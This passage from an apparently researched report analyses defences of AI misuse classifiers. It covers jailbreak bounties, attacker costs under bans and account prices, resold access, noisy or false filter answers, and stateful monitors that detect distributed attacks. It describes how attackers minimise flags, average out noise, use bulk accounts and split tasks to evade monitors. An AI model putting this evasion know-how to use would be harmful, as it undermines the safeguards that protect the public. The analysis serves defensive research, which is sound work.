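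People also disagree about which successful bypasses matter. The US government considered one bypass of Fable 5's filter serious enough to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic called the bypass minor because it unlocked only routine defensive work and because every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, and as of 30 June 2026 it knew of none for Fable 5.

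### Whether filters are getting harder to break

Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse have probably become harder to break. The newer designs did better than the old one in broadly similar bounties, and they refused far fewer harmless queries than the first prototype. The times AISI's testers needed to break safeguards suggest the same trend for biological misuse, and those testers don't work for the companies.

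The size of the improvement is much less certain. Between the trials of the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. It also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so testers had less reason to report an attack that got answers to six of the eight, even though it would have counted as a serious finding. The larger top prize and the sample questions should have had the opposite effect. There is no way to tell which changes mattered more, and testers reported too few findings on the three newer systems to rank them.

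The trend doesn't extend to the whole industry. In July 2026, an attacker could still break the safeguards on two leading companies' models for less than the price of a phone, and a model with strong protection against biological misuse may have little protection against other misuse. All the trials in which people attacked by hand will also become less informative as attackers automate their searches.

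### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

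The release pause is separate from Anthropic's widely reported decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted that decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

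The pause is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic considered its filters inadequate for the next models, because a company has less reason to exaggerate when it postpones its own products than when it advertises a successful bounty. It isn't evidence that the filters had got worse, since filters can become harder to break every year and still be inadequate if the models they guard become dangerous faster. A filter that takes thirty hours of skilled work to break may be enough for a model that adds little to what a textbook contains, but far too weak for one that could guide a novice through a whole weapons project.

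## Rate limits, account bans and the price of new accounts

A query that a safety classifier flags costs an attacker about as much to send as one it allows, but it also counts against the account that sent it. After enough flags, the company may close the account, and the attacker has to open, buy or steal another. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's total cost as

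cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the cost of sending one, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Researchers who designed attacks had mostly tried to reduce Q_total, which is the right goal only if flags have no consequences.

### Attacks designed to avoid flags

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks that use yes-or-no feedback, and the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries. Some queries measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. An attacker can do this with a single flag by approaching in small steps from the allowed side, as in the toy search with 100 features. The others test whether a small change helps. Near the boundary, about half of these tests are flagged, and the attacker can't avoid this without already knowing where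 the boundary is.

The researchers redesigned the attacks to rely more on the first kind of query, which cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction came from modifying an attack called OPT, but OPT was already wasteful, and another existing attack, HopSkipJump, triggered far fewer flags even before the redesign. The table compares the attacks using the paper's median figures and gives costs in units of one ordinary query.

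| Attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, original | 4,975 | 4,756 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
| OPT, fewest flags | 686 | About 1.7 million | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
| OPT, compromise | About 1,200 | About 22,000 | 1.2 million | 12.2 million |
| HopSkipJump, original | 953 | 799 | 1.0 million | 9.5 million |
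| HopSkipJump, fewest flags | About 610 | About 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Facebook, for example, let users put 1,000 photos in one album but suspended posting for a day after seven violations. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much, the original HopSkipJump is the cheapest attack in the table. At 10,000 times, its modified version saves about a quarter.

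Another modified attack did better against a commercial detector of pornographic images. It triggered 79 flags per image instead of 172, while total queries rose only from 225 to 311. If each account were banned after seven flags, the attacker would need 12 accounts per image instead of 25.

Attacks that minimise only flags can run into limits on ordinary use. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives an example based on the rules of X, formerly Twitter. If X suspends an account after 10 violations, 100 flags use up 10 accounts. But an attack that keeps flags that low may also need a million unflagged posts, which would take about 400 accounts at 2,400 posts a day each. This estimate assumes that the attacker sends all the posts in one day. Ten accounts could send them in six weeks.

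Salmani and colleagues' attacks account for the price of both flagged and unflagged queries. They test a point closer to the allowed side of the remaining range, instead of the middle as an ordinary search does. If a flag costs nine times as much as an unflagged query, for example, each test is a tenth of the way into the range from the allowed side. When a flag costs 1,000 times as much, the ordinary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method. They report improvements of up to 40%, but the gains are small when a flag costs only two or five times as much as an unflagged query.

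Both papers tested only image classifiers. An attacker can change an image in tiny steps and stop just short of the classifier's boundary, but changing one word can move a text request a long way. Even with images, Debenedetti and colleagues found the commercial detector much harder to evade, probably because it accepted only whole-number colour values, which ruled out the smallest steps. Attackers may therefore find it harder to reduce the number of flagged queries when they attack text classifiers.

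### What bans add to the bill

Davies and colleagues' attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, which cost $330. Suppose that in an attack of this size, the classifier flags half of the queries, the company closes an account at its tenth flag, and a new account costs $1. The attacker would then draw 330,000 flags and use up 33,000 accounts. Those accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries.

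The next table shows how the total changes if the attacker can trigger fewer flags. The last two rows use the ratios Debenedetti and colleagues measured for OPT. The last column assumes that every account needs a checked identity and that this raises its price to $50, which is a guess.

| Search | Accounts | Query bill | Total at $1 an account | Total at $50 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 660,000 queries flagged | 33,000 | $330 | $33,330 | $1,650,330 |
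| Flags fall sevenfold, unflagged queries unchanged | 4,715 | $189 | $4,904 | $235,939 |
| Flags fall 4.1-fold, unflagged queries rise 4.6-fold | 8,069 | $803 | $8,872 | $404,253 |
| Flags fall 7.25-fold, unflagged queries rise 352-fold | 4,552 | $58,096 | $62,648 | $285,696 |

With $1 accounts, the attack that triggers the fewest flags costs nearly twice as much as the original, because it sends 116 million queries. It becomes cheaper than the original once accounts cost more than about $2. Attackers can therefore respond to a higher account price by switching attacks, and their total cost rises by a smaller percentage than the price does.

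The result also depends on how quickly the company acts. OpenAI usually waits seven days between warning an account and cutting it off. Without a rate limit, that would give a single account time to finish a search as fast as the one Davies and colleagues ran against OpenAI's classifier. Bans have the effect shown in the table only if the tenth flag closes the account automatically.

Bans are much less effective against attacks that need few queries. Anvil needed about 2,800 messages for each of its hardest tasks. If the classifier flagged half of them, an outsider with a similar tool would use up 140 accounts per task, which would cost $140.

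### What new accounts cost

Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for many accounts run by one party. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, to study the market for them. The median price was four cents, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day. At that price, 33,000 accounts would cost $1,320.

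Checks at sign-up added little to the price of each account. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand on average, compared with $30 without one. The same sellers offered Facebook accounts for 10 cents each, or 45 cents to $1.50 each with a verified phone number. When Twitter made sellers solve a CAPTCHA to sign up, 92% of their attempts failed, but they kept trying until they had enough accounts.

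Twitter then suspended 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered, including their unsold stock. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived, and two weeks later 54% were. Listed prices hardly changed, but if sellers didn't replace suspended accounts, a buyer would have paid ten times as much per working account at first and about twice as much two weeks later.

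According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, a fake phone verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and identification rules are stricter. Verifying 33,000 accounts would cost $8,580 with American numbers and about $163,000 with Japanese ones. An attacker will use the cheapest country that the service accepts, so strict rules in Japan don't protect a service that also accepts British numbers. Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and over 90% with another.

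These are prices for social media and shopping sites, and an account that can send paid queries to an AI model usually also needs a payment method. A dollar per account is plausible for the example, but the true price could be several times higher or lower.

### The distillation campaigns

Attackers have already obtained accounts at AI companies on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

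Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation, and TechInformed reported that none of the three it accused had responded publicly at the time. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses and request data, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. They could last that long partly because most of the requests looked like ordinary coding or data analysis, which a misuse classifier isn't designed to flag. In the worked example, an account lasts only 20 queries. At that rate, 24,000 accounts would provide 480,000 queries, or nearly three-quarters of the search. An organisation with the resources of an AI company could therefore probably get enough accounts for a long search, but one person with a few hundred dollars would be much less likely to.

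### Bans and honest users

If a company closed every account at its tenth flag, it would ban legitimate users, because classifiers also flag harmless queries. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 50 harmless queries a day gets a false flag about every 40 days and reaches ten flags in a little over a year. A business that sends 100,000 a day would reach ten in about five hours.

The company could instead limit the share of an account's queries that can be flagged, say to 1%. But an attacker could then add harmless queries to the search to stay under the limit. Hiding 330,000 flags among 33 million queries would cost $16,500, half the price of the 33,000 accounts, and the attacker might need very few accounts.

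Usage caps make padding slower. If each account can send 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with 100 accounts would need about 11 months to send 33 million. By then, the company may well have retrained the classifier. The same cap would block most queries from a business that sends 100,000 a day, so companies need to give established customers higher limits, which makes those accounts more attractive to steal.

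Twitter's mass suspension gives some idea of how often bans affect honest users. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and 93% of those requests came from fraudulent accounts. Thomas and colleagues concluded that about 58 in every million suspensions were mistakes. The true number may be higher, since some honest users probably never appealed. Twitter was also looking for accounts that software had registered in bulk, and these are easier to tell from honest accounts than a jailbreaker is from a biologist asking legitimate questions.

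False flags on an AI service are likely to fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the 50 queries a virologist sends each day, she reaches ten flags in ten days.

### Identity checks and vetted access

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would start checking the identity of some new users, according to the login-security company Okta. The user shows a government ID and takes a live selfie, and an outside company, Persona, compares them. ChinaTalk reports that only certain uses or signs of abuse trigger the checks.

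Selective checks spare most honest users, but an attacker can abandon an account as soon as the company asks for a document. If the company asked at the third flag, the search in the example would use up 110,000 unchecked accounts at $1 each, over three times the original cost. An honest user with three false flags could show a passport and carry on. Thomas and colleagues recommended using phone checks in a similar way, for accounts that look suspicious but not suspicious enough to close.

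Identity checks can link a named person to everything they have asked a chatbot, including medical and legal questions, and a leak of ID documents and selfies would be hard to undo. Some people have no suitable ID, and others, such as whistleblowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A mistaken ban is also more serious when it applies to a person rather than an account, because the person can't just open another one.

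Less intrusive methods can also single out honest users. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones so it could track resellers who serve China. Most people in those time zones are not resellers. Anthropic has said it will remove the system because it now has other ways to detect resellers.

Under vetted access, a company checks who a customer is and why they need help with sensitive work, then relaxes the filter or tolerates more flags for that customer. The virologist could keep working while the filter stays strict for everyone else. Large institutions will qualify more easily than students or independent researchers, though, and independent researchers are often the ones who find flaws in safeguards. Special routes also attract fraud. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research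 programmes and startups, which it said were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Resold and stolen access

Identity checks have not stopped the resale of access. ChinaTalk found that people in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell access, could usually buy it from resellers at 10% of the official price. A reseller sends many customers' requests through its own accounts, so they never face an identity check. One service that Okta investigated, Poison Claude, had 881 users and relied on free credit for new accounts, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service offered. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price, which would reduce the $330 query bill to $17 to $50.

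Buying access from a reseller has drawbacks for someone searching for a jailbreak. The reseller can read every request, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that some resellers secretly substitute other models, in which case the attacker would be testing the wrong safeguards. Resellers also have a reason to drop customers whose requests get flagged, since each ban loses them an account that may still have credit on it.

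Accounts that have already passed an identity check are for sale too, at least on other platforms. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling TikTok accounts advertised as verified under China's real-name rules. Thieves can also avoid checks by stealing session tokens, the files that keep a user logged in. As Gizmodo explains, whoever copies a token takes over the session without the password. The thief then acts under the owner's verified identity, and any flags count against the owner.

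Many buyers of resold access seem to be ordinary developers who want a lower price or live where the company doesn't sell. Their demand keeps resellers in business, and attackers can hide among them. If a reseller spreads one attacker's queries over thousands of accounts, each account may show only a few flags among many harmless requests, too few for a ban. A company that counts flags per account would miss the attack unless it could also link the accounts by their traffic.

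## Hiding, delaying or falsifying the filter's answer

Bans increase what an attacker loses with each flag. A company can also make each flag less informative by saying less about it, acting on it later, or returning something false. But honest users get the same answers as attackers, and some of these methods harm them more than others do.

### Scores, reasons and stages

Hiding scores doesn't harm most users, although it would inconvenience developers who tune their own filters. It also stops attackers from using scores to see which failed queries came closer to getting through. But attackers still see whether each query got through, and Davies and colleagues found universal jailbreaks against two commercial systems using only that information.

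An attacker can also use yes-or-no answers to train a copy of the filter. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate the trained classifier from its decisions. Their experiments with two kinds of spam filter, trained on Enron email, broadly supported this. The theorem guarantees that the copy agrees with the filter on nearly all typical inputs. But a jailbreaker is looking for rare inputs that the filter gets wrong, and a copy that matches the filter on 99.9% of traffic could still be useless for finding them.

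A filter can hide its scores more easily than its reasons, because honest users need the reasons. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice, to which an attacker has added a new bank account. A filter blocks the payment. If the filter gives no reason, the agent abandons the task. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two records, the attacker forges a second record. It does better to explain that the user's request covers changing the amount but not the recipient, because the agent can then finish the task and the attacker has nothing to forge.

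The researchers tested three kinds of message on 474 tasks, with an attacker who read every one.

| Message after a block | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, following written rules about what to reveal | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training against an attacker who reads it | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Explaining blocks under the written rules let about 40 more attacks through and barely helped users. The training in the last row also changed which actions the filter blocked, so that result can't be attributed to the messages alone. Man and colleagues also tested a stronger model as the filter, keeping the trained decision rules and changing only the message. Replacing the fixed refusal with trained explanations raised completed tasks from 60.1% to 86.1%, while successful attacks stayed at about 22%.

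So giving no reason for a block can hurt users, and a carefully written reason can be nearly as safe. But in these tests the attacker was interfering with somebody else's legitimate task, so the message could point to the legitimate part. The tests didn't cover cases where the attacker is the person making the request, such as someone asking for weapons advice, and there may be no legitimate part to point to.

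Hiding which stage blocked a query would hinder attacks such as STACK, which beat a series of safeguards one at a time. A uniform error message is not enough, because if an output classifier stops an answer halfway through, the user has already seen the first half and knows that the request passed the input check. To hide this, the company would have to hold back every answer until all the checks had finished. If an answer took 20 seconds to write, honest users would wait that long before seeing any of it, instead of reading along. The company would also have to make blocks from different stages take the same time and cost the same.

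### Random answers

Suppose a filter flips 20% of its answers at random, independently each time. In the earlier toy search for one position among 1,000, ten answers in a row would all be right only 11% of the time. But the attacker can send each query 11 times and believe the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least six of the 11 answers are flipped, which has probability

Σ C(11,k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11,

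or about 1.2%. All ten steps then come out right 89% of the time, for 110 queries instead of 10. With 21 repeats, the figure is 99%. Noise therefore multiplies the attacker's queries without stopping the search. If Davies and colleagues had needed 11 repeats of every query to Anthropic's classifiers, the bill would have risen from $330 to $3,630. The number of flags would also have risen 11-fold, which could matter more if the company bans accounts.

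No company could use this much noise anyway. The filter would block a fifth of the harmless queries it normally allows and let through a fifth of the harmful ones it normally blocks. An attacker could skip the search and resend a plainly harmful request, which would get through in five tries on average.

A safer filter would randomly block some allowed queries but never pass one it would normally block. A single pass would then prove that a query is on the allowed side of the boundary. If the filter randomly blocks 20% of allowed queries, an allowed query is blocked three times in a row only 0.8% of the time. An attacker who resubmits each query until it either passes or has been blocked three times needs about two tries per query near the boundary. The filter would therefore double the attacker's work while blocking a fifth of honest users' allowed queries.

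Another option is to switch at random between two different classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li worked out when this helps. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and suppose the attacker builds a message to fool one of them. If the filter uses each classifier half the time, the message meets the one it was built for half the time and gets through. The other half of the time, it gets through with probability 1 − Δ. Its overall chance is

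½ + ½(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2.

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 1% of inputs can disagree on at most 2%, so the message would still get through at least 99% of the time. More accurate classifiers agree more often, so switching between them helps less. In the spam experiments, switching likewise made the filter harder to copy when both classifiers had little training data, but the benefit faded as the training data grew.

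Two classifiers might disagree about disguised messages much more often than Δ suggests, because these messages aren't typical inputs. Even so, an attacker who can retry needs to fool only one of them. If the company instead runs both on every query and blocks whatever either one flags, the attacker has to fool both. Running both takes more computing and causes more false alarms, but it is usually a better use of a second classifier when the filter must stop every attempt.

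Vorobeychik and Li also found that the best policy is nearly always either to use the two classifiers equally often or to use only one. Against a targeted attacker, who picks one input to get through, equal use is best, even if one classifier is less accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, the defender should usually use only the better one. A jailbreaker is closer to a targeted attacker. Lisý (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion about varying a single classifier's threshold. In a model of network intrusion detection, random thresholds forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the defender's expected losses.

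### An experiment with noise

A less destructive way to randomise is to add a little noise to the input before classifying it. Clear cases keep the same answer, and the noise mostly affects inputs near the boundary, where attackers search. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a small amount of noise neutralised most query-based attacks on image classifiers, with almost no loss of accuracy.

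In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues argued that such results overestimated how well small noise protects a classifier, because the attackers hadn't adjusted to it. These attacks change an image slightly and check whether the classifier's score moves. Noise larger than the attacker's change hides its effect on the score, but the attacker can respond with larger changes. An attack called NES almost never failed when its changes were as large as the noise. Attackers can't keep increasing the size of their changes indefinitely, though, because large changes make the search less precise.

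Qin and colleagues then let attackers tune their step sizes and average up to ten answers per query. The table gives the success rates of three of the seven attacks within 10,000 queries, on a set of small photographs.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Square attack | Bandit attack | ECO attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.6% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 88% | 52% | 31% |
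| More noise, after training on noisy images | 92.4% | 62% | 16% | 13% |
| More noise, after training on attacks | 87.4% | 27% | 11% | 9% |

Noise alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by three percentage points. The Square attack still succeeded 88% of the time, but its successes took more than five times as many queries as without the noise. On larger photographs, the noise lowered another classifier's accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. The best protection lowered accuracy by more than nine points, and much of that protection came from training on attacks.

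Averaging helped attackers less than the coin-flip example suggests. When NES used the average of ten answers instead of a single answer, with ten times the query limit, its failure rate fell from 48% to 34%, but a successful attack took about four times as many queries. One reason is that averaging over noisy copies of an image gives the classifier's average answer for nearby images, which may differ from its answer for the image itself.

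These results come from attacks on image classifiers that returned scores. A safety classifier can tolerate much less loss of accuracy. If noise made it block one extra harmless query in 100, the extra refusals alone would be 20 times the 0.05% refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system. Text is also harder than an image to change slightly. A developer could add noise to the classifier's internal numbers instead, but the image results don't show how well that would work.

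### Noise that doesn't change

Averaging works only if the filter adds fresh noise to each repeat of a query. A company can prevent averaging by calculating the noise from the query's text and a secret key, using a cryptographic function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The filter blocks a query x when s(x) + n(x) ≥ τ, where s is the score, τ is the threshold and n(x) is the keyed noise. The same query always gets the same n(x), so an attacker who sends it 11 times gets the same answer each time.

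The attacker can vary the query instead. If an extra comma produces new noise, 11 versions with different punctuation are nearly as good as 11 repeats. The filter can strip punctuation and spacing before it calculates the noise, but it can't reduce every paraphrase of a request to one standard form. Attackers would then have to test paraphrases, which might change the score, so averaging would be slower and less reliable but still possible.

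Fixing the noise with a key also means that a jailbreak close to the boundary will keep passing once it has passed, until the company changes the key. With fresh noise, it would work on some tries and fail on others. Giving each account its own key would make a borderline jailbreak less useful to share, but an attacker with many accounts could send the same query from each and average the answers.

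### Acting later

Facebook hid its decisions from attackers. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a defence that was making 25 billion checks a day by March 2011. It divides the contest between attacker and company into four phases. The attacker has the advantage in the first two, which last until the company detects the attack and then until it puts a response in place. The company has the advantage in the last two, which last until the attacker notices the response and then until the attacker finds a way round it. Facebook detected one phishing attack in its eighth hour, after the number of messages had grown rapidly.

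Hiding the response is meant to lengthen the third phase. Facebook showed a suspected phishing account its own messages as if they had been sent, but hid them from everyone else. An attacker who checked only the sending account would think the attack was still working. Checking from a second account could reveal the trick, much as spammers used test accounts to see what reached the inbox. Stein and colleagues don't report how much time the trick gained. Facebook used it alongside visible responses, such as blocking an action or disabling an account.

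The method depends on the sender and the victim being different people. A phisher wants someone else to read the message, so Facebook can withhold it without the phisher noticing. Someone attacking a chatbot wants to read the answer themselves, so they notice at once if it doesn't arrive.

Bans are easier to delay. Some online games ban cheaters in batches, days or weeks after detecting them. If a cheat's developer releases a new version every day and a ban can arrive up to 14 days after detection, any of 14 versions might have triggered it. The developer can identify the detected version by running each one on its own account and waiting, but that takes more accounts, and each test can take two weeks.

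A cheater who keeps playing a game for two weeks spoils some matches, but dangerous instructions from an AI model can't be taken back. An AI company can therefore delay banning an account, but it has to block dangerous answers immediately, and the attacker uses those blocks to guide the search. Delaying the ban mainly hides which pattern of behaviour gave the account away. It also leaves the account open for more queries, which outweighs that benefit if the attacker is sending several a second.

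### False answers

If a company can't hide that it blocked a query, it can pretend that the query succeeded. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a system that does this whenever the guarded model refuses a request. A second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, such as a meaningless string of symbols presented as coded instructions. Another model judges whether the reply is convincing, and the system revises it until it is or the attempts run out.

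Automated attacks usually include a judge that stops the search when an answer looks harmful enough. The researchers ran four such attacks on six models. On GPT-4.1-mini, false answers cut the average success rate of the two strongest attacks from 89% to 33%. When the model already had an output filter, they cut the rate from 30% to 19%. In one set of tests, about 69% of the successful defences happened because the attacker's judge accepted a false answer and stopped the search.

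The test favoured the defence because Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to check their false answers and to run the attackers' judges. A judge based on the stronger GPT-5 was fooled almost as easily, giving 100 false answers an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance. But none of the attackers knew that the system might return false answers, which also helped the defence. An attacker who knew could tell the program to keep searching after an apparent success, or to reject any answer it couldn't decode.

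In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used vague and misleading replies to waste an attacker's time over a long conversation. Their system misled attackers in 53% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 32% for four other defences. It also deliberately slowed each exchange to between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds, but a program can get round this by running many conversations at once. An attack they call adaptive, which packs the whole request into one carefully written prompt, succeeded 2% to 17% of the time, but they don't describe telling the attackers about the deception.

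Research on other kinds of decoy provides better evidence about informed attackers. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested fake weaknesses planted in software to distract AI agents looking for real ones. When the researchers warned the agent that the code might contain decoys, the decoys still reduced the number of real weaknesses it confirmed by 37.2% and took up about 30% of the text it generated. The warning also lowered the number of real finds in code without decoys, because the agent treated genuine weaknesses as possible decoys.

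This suggests that the value of a false answer depends on how hard it is to check. Someone who asks for a working attack program can run it and learn within seconds that it fails, but checking instructions for growing a pathogen may take a laboratory and several weeks, and a novice can't judge them by reading. A novice who knows that some answers are false also has reason to distrust the answer from a jailbreak that worked. The deception could then work even when it isn't secret, just as decoys slowed an agent that had been warned. None of these studies tested this with people seeking biological help, and an expert would be much harder to fool.

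A convincing false answer in chemistry or biology must also be safe to follow, because a reader who doesn't notice the error could otherwise cause an explosion or a poisoning. The symbol strings that fooled automated judges avoid this problem, but they would fool few people.

Decoys can work without lying to users. *AgentShield* (2026) describes fake tools that an AI agent has no legitimate reason to use, so a call to one suggests that an attacker has taken control of the agent. The researchers tested 48 attacks designed to avoid these traps, for a total of 1,728 runs across four models. Some of the attackers knew the fake tools' names or the whole design. Seven successful attacks on the open-source models escaped detection. None did on the two commercial models, but only 43 attacks succeeded there, all on one model, so the true escape rate could be as high as 7%. Such traps can help catch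 hijacked agents, but they are less useful against a person asking a chatbot for dangerous information, because that doesn't require any tools.

### What honest users lose

Zhao and colleagues found that their system had no effect on the model's performance on a standard test of following instructions. The test uses ordinary requests, which the model seldom refuses, so the result is little evidence of how the system affects people whose legitimate requests look dangerous. The virologist in the earlier example, whom the filter wrongly flags once a day, would get one false answer a day with no sign that it was false. That could spoil an experiment or harm a patient, whereas a refusal would only have delayed her.

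She also couldn't appeal, because she wouldn't know that the filter had flagged her. The company then loses complaints, which are one of the few ways it learns about false positives. Covert blocking can therefore make a filter look more accurate than it is, even to the people who run it.

Once users know that an AI product sometimes gives deliberately false answers about toxicology, even a doctor the filter never flags has reason to doubt every answer it gives on the subject. Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users at first, then abandoned the policy. A company can avoid deceiving users by giving a true but less detailed answer and telling them it is less detailed. Anthropic's fallback to a less capable model could work this way. The attacker then learns that the filter reacted, but an honest user gets some help and knows to look elsewhere for the rest.

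Secrecy also makes safeguards harder for outsiders to test. A researcher who receives a convincing false answer may report a jailbreak that doesn't exist, or stop looking before finding a real one. Automated tests would have the same problem, because false answers are designed to fool the programs these tests use as judges. A company can give approved testers the true results, as Anthropic did when it told participants in its first bounty which of their answers had passed. Researchers without that access would have to work out which answers were real, as an attacker would.

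## Detecting the search and repairing the filter

A company receives every query an attacker sends, and the queries in a search tend to resemble one another. Stateful detection means keeping a record of past queries and checking it for sequences that look like an attacker's search. It can work even when the filter allows most of the queries. If the search succeeds anyway, the same record can help the company find the jailbreak and repair the filter.

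### Looking for near-identical queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector of this kind built for an image classifier. It saves each user's recent queries and converts every picture into a list of 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar lists to pictures that look alike. For each new picture, it finds the 50 most similar ones from the same user and calculates their average distance from it. If that average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. The company can then close the account immediately, or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detector.

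The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would trigger the detector. They ran two attacks that used only the label the classifier gave each picture, and both always succeeded eventually. The Boundary attack took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while a version of NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377.

Both figures work out to one detection every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught the attacks about as early as it could. An attacker who knew this could abandon each account after 50 queries and never trigger the detector, but would still need about 295 accounts for an average Boundary attack.

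A stateful detector also checks allowed queries, which limits on flags don't count. Debenedetti and colleagues' most cautious version of the OPT attack drew only 686 flags but sent about 1.7 million allowed queries. If a stateful detector caught that attack as quickly as it caught these two, the attacker would use up about 33,000 accounts.

Chen and colleagues also tried to beat their own detector. They altered each picture before sending it, for example by rotating or brightening it, to make successive queries look less alike while keeping the classifier's answers informative. Some alterations ruined the NES attack and others made it work better, but all of them triggered at least 100 detections on average. A neural network trained to disguise the pictures did better than these simple alterations, but the detector still caught it.

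At $1 an account, 100 detections would cost the attacker $100. That is a lot for one misclassified picture, but very little for a universal jailbreak. Detection also fails against an attacker who runs the whole search on a private copy or a similar model and sends only the finished input.

### Honest users who repeat themselves

To catch disguised copies, a detector has to treat less similar queries as related, which also makes it report more honest users. Designers mostly chose detector settings by trial and error until Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). They derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and tested the theory on several datasets.

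The trade-off is probably worse for a chatbot than Chen and colleagues' 0.1% suggests. They assume that honest users send unrelated pictures, but a programmer may send 60 versions of the same file in an afternoon, and a company's software may put the same page of instructions before every customer's question. Text also causes the opposite problem, since two versions of a dangerous request may share almost no words. A detector for text therefore needs to compare meanings, and to have some evidence of harm besides similarity.

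### Tests on language models

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their simulated attacker splits a hacking task into pieces that look like ordinary engineering work and sends them from different accounts. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

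The new monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then compares the request's meaning with groups of earlier requests from all users, and either adds it to the nearest group or starts a new one. If a request is fairly suspicious, or if the highest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

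The researchers hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
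| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

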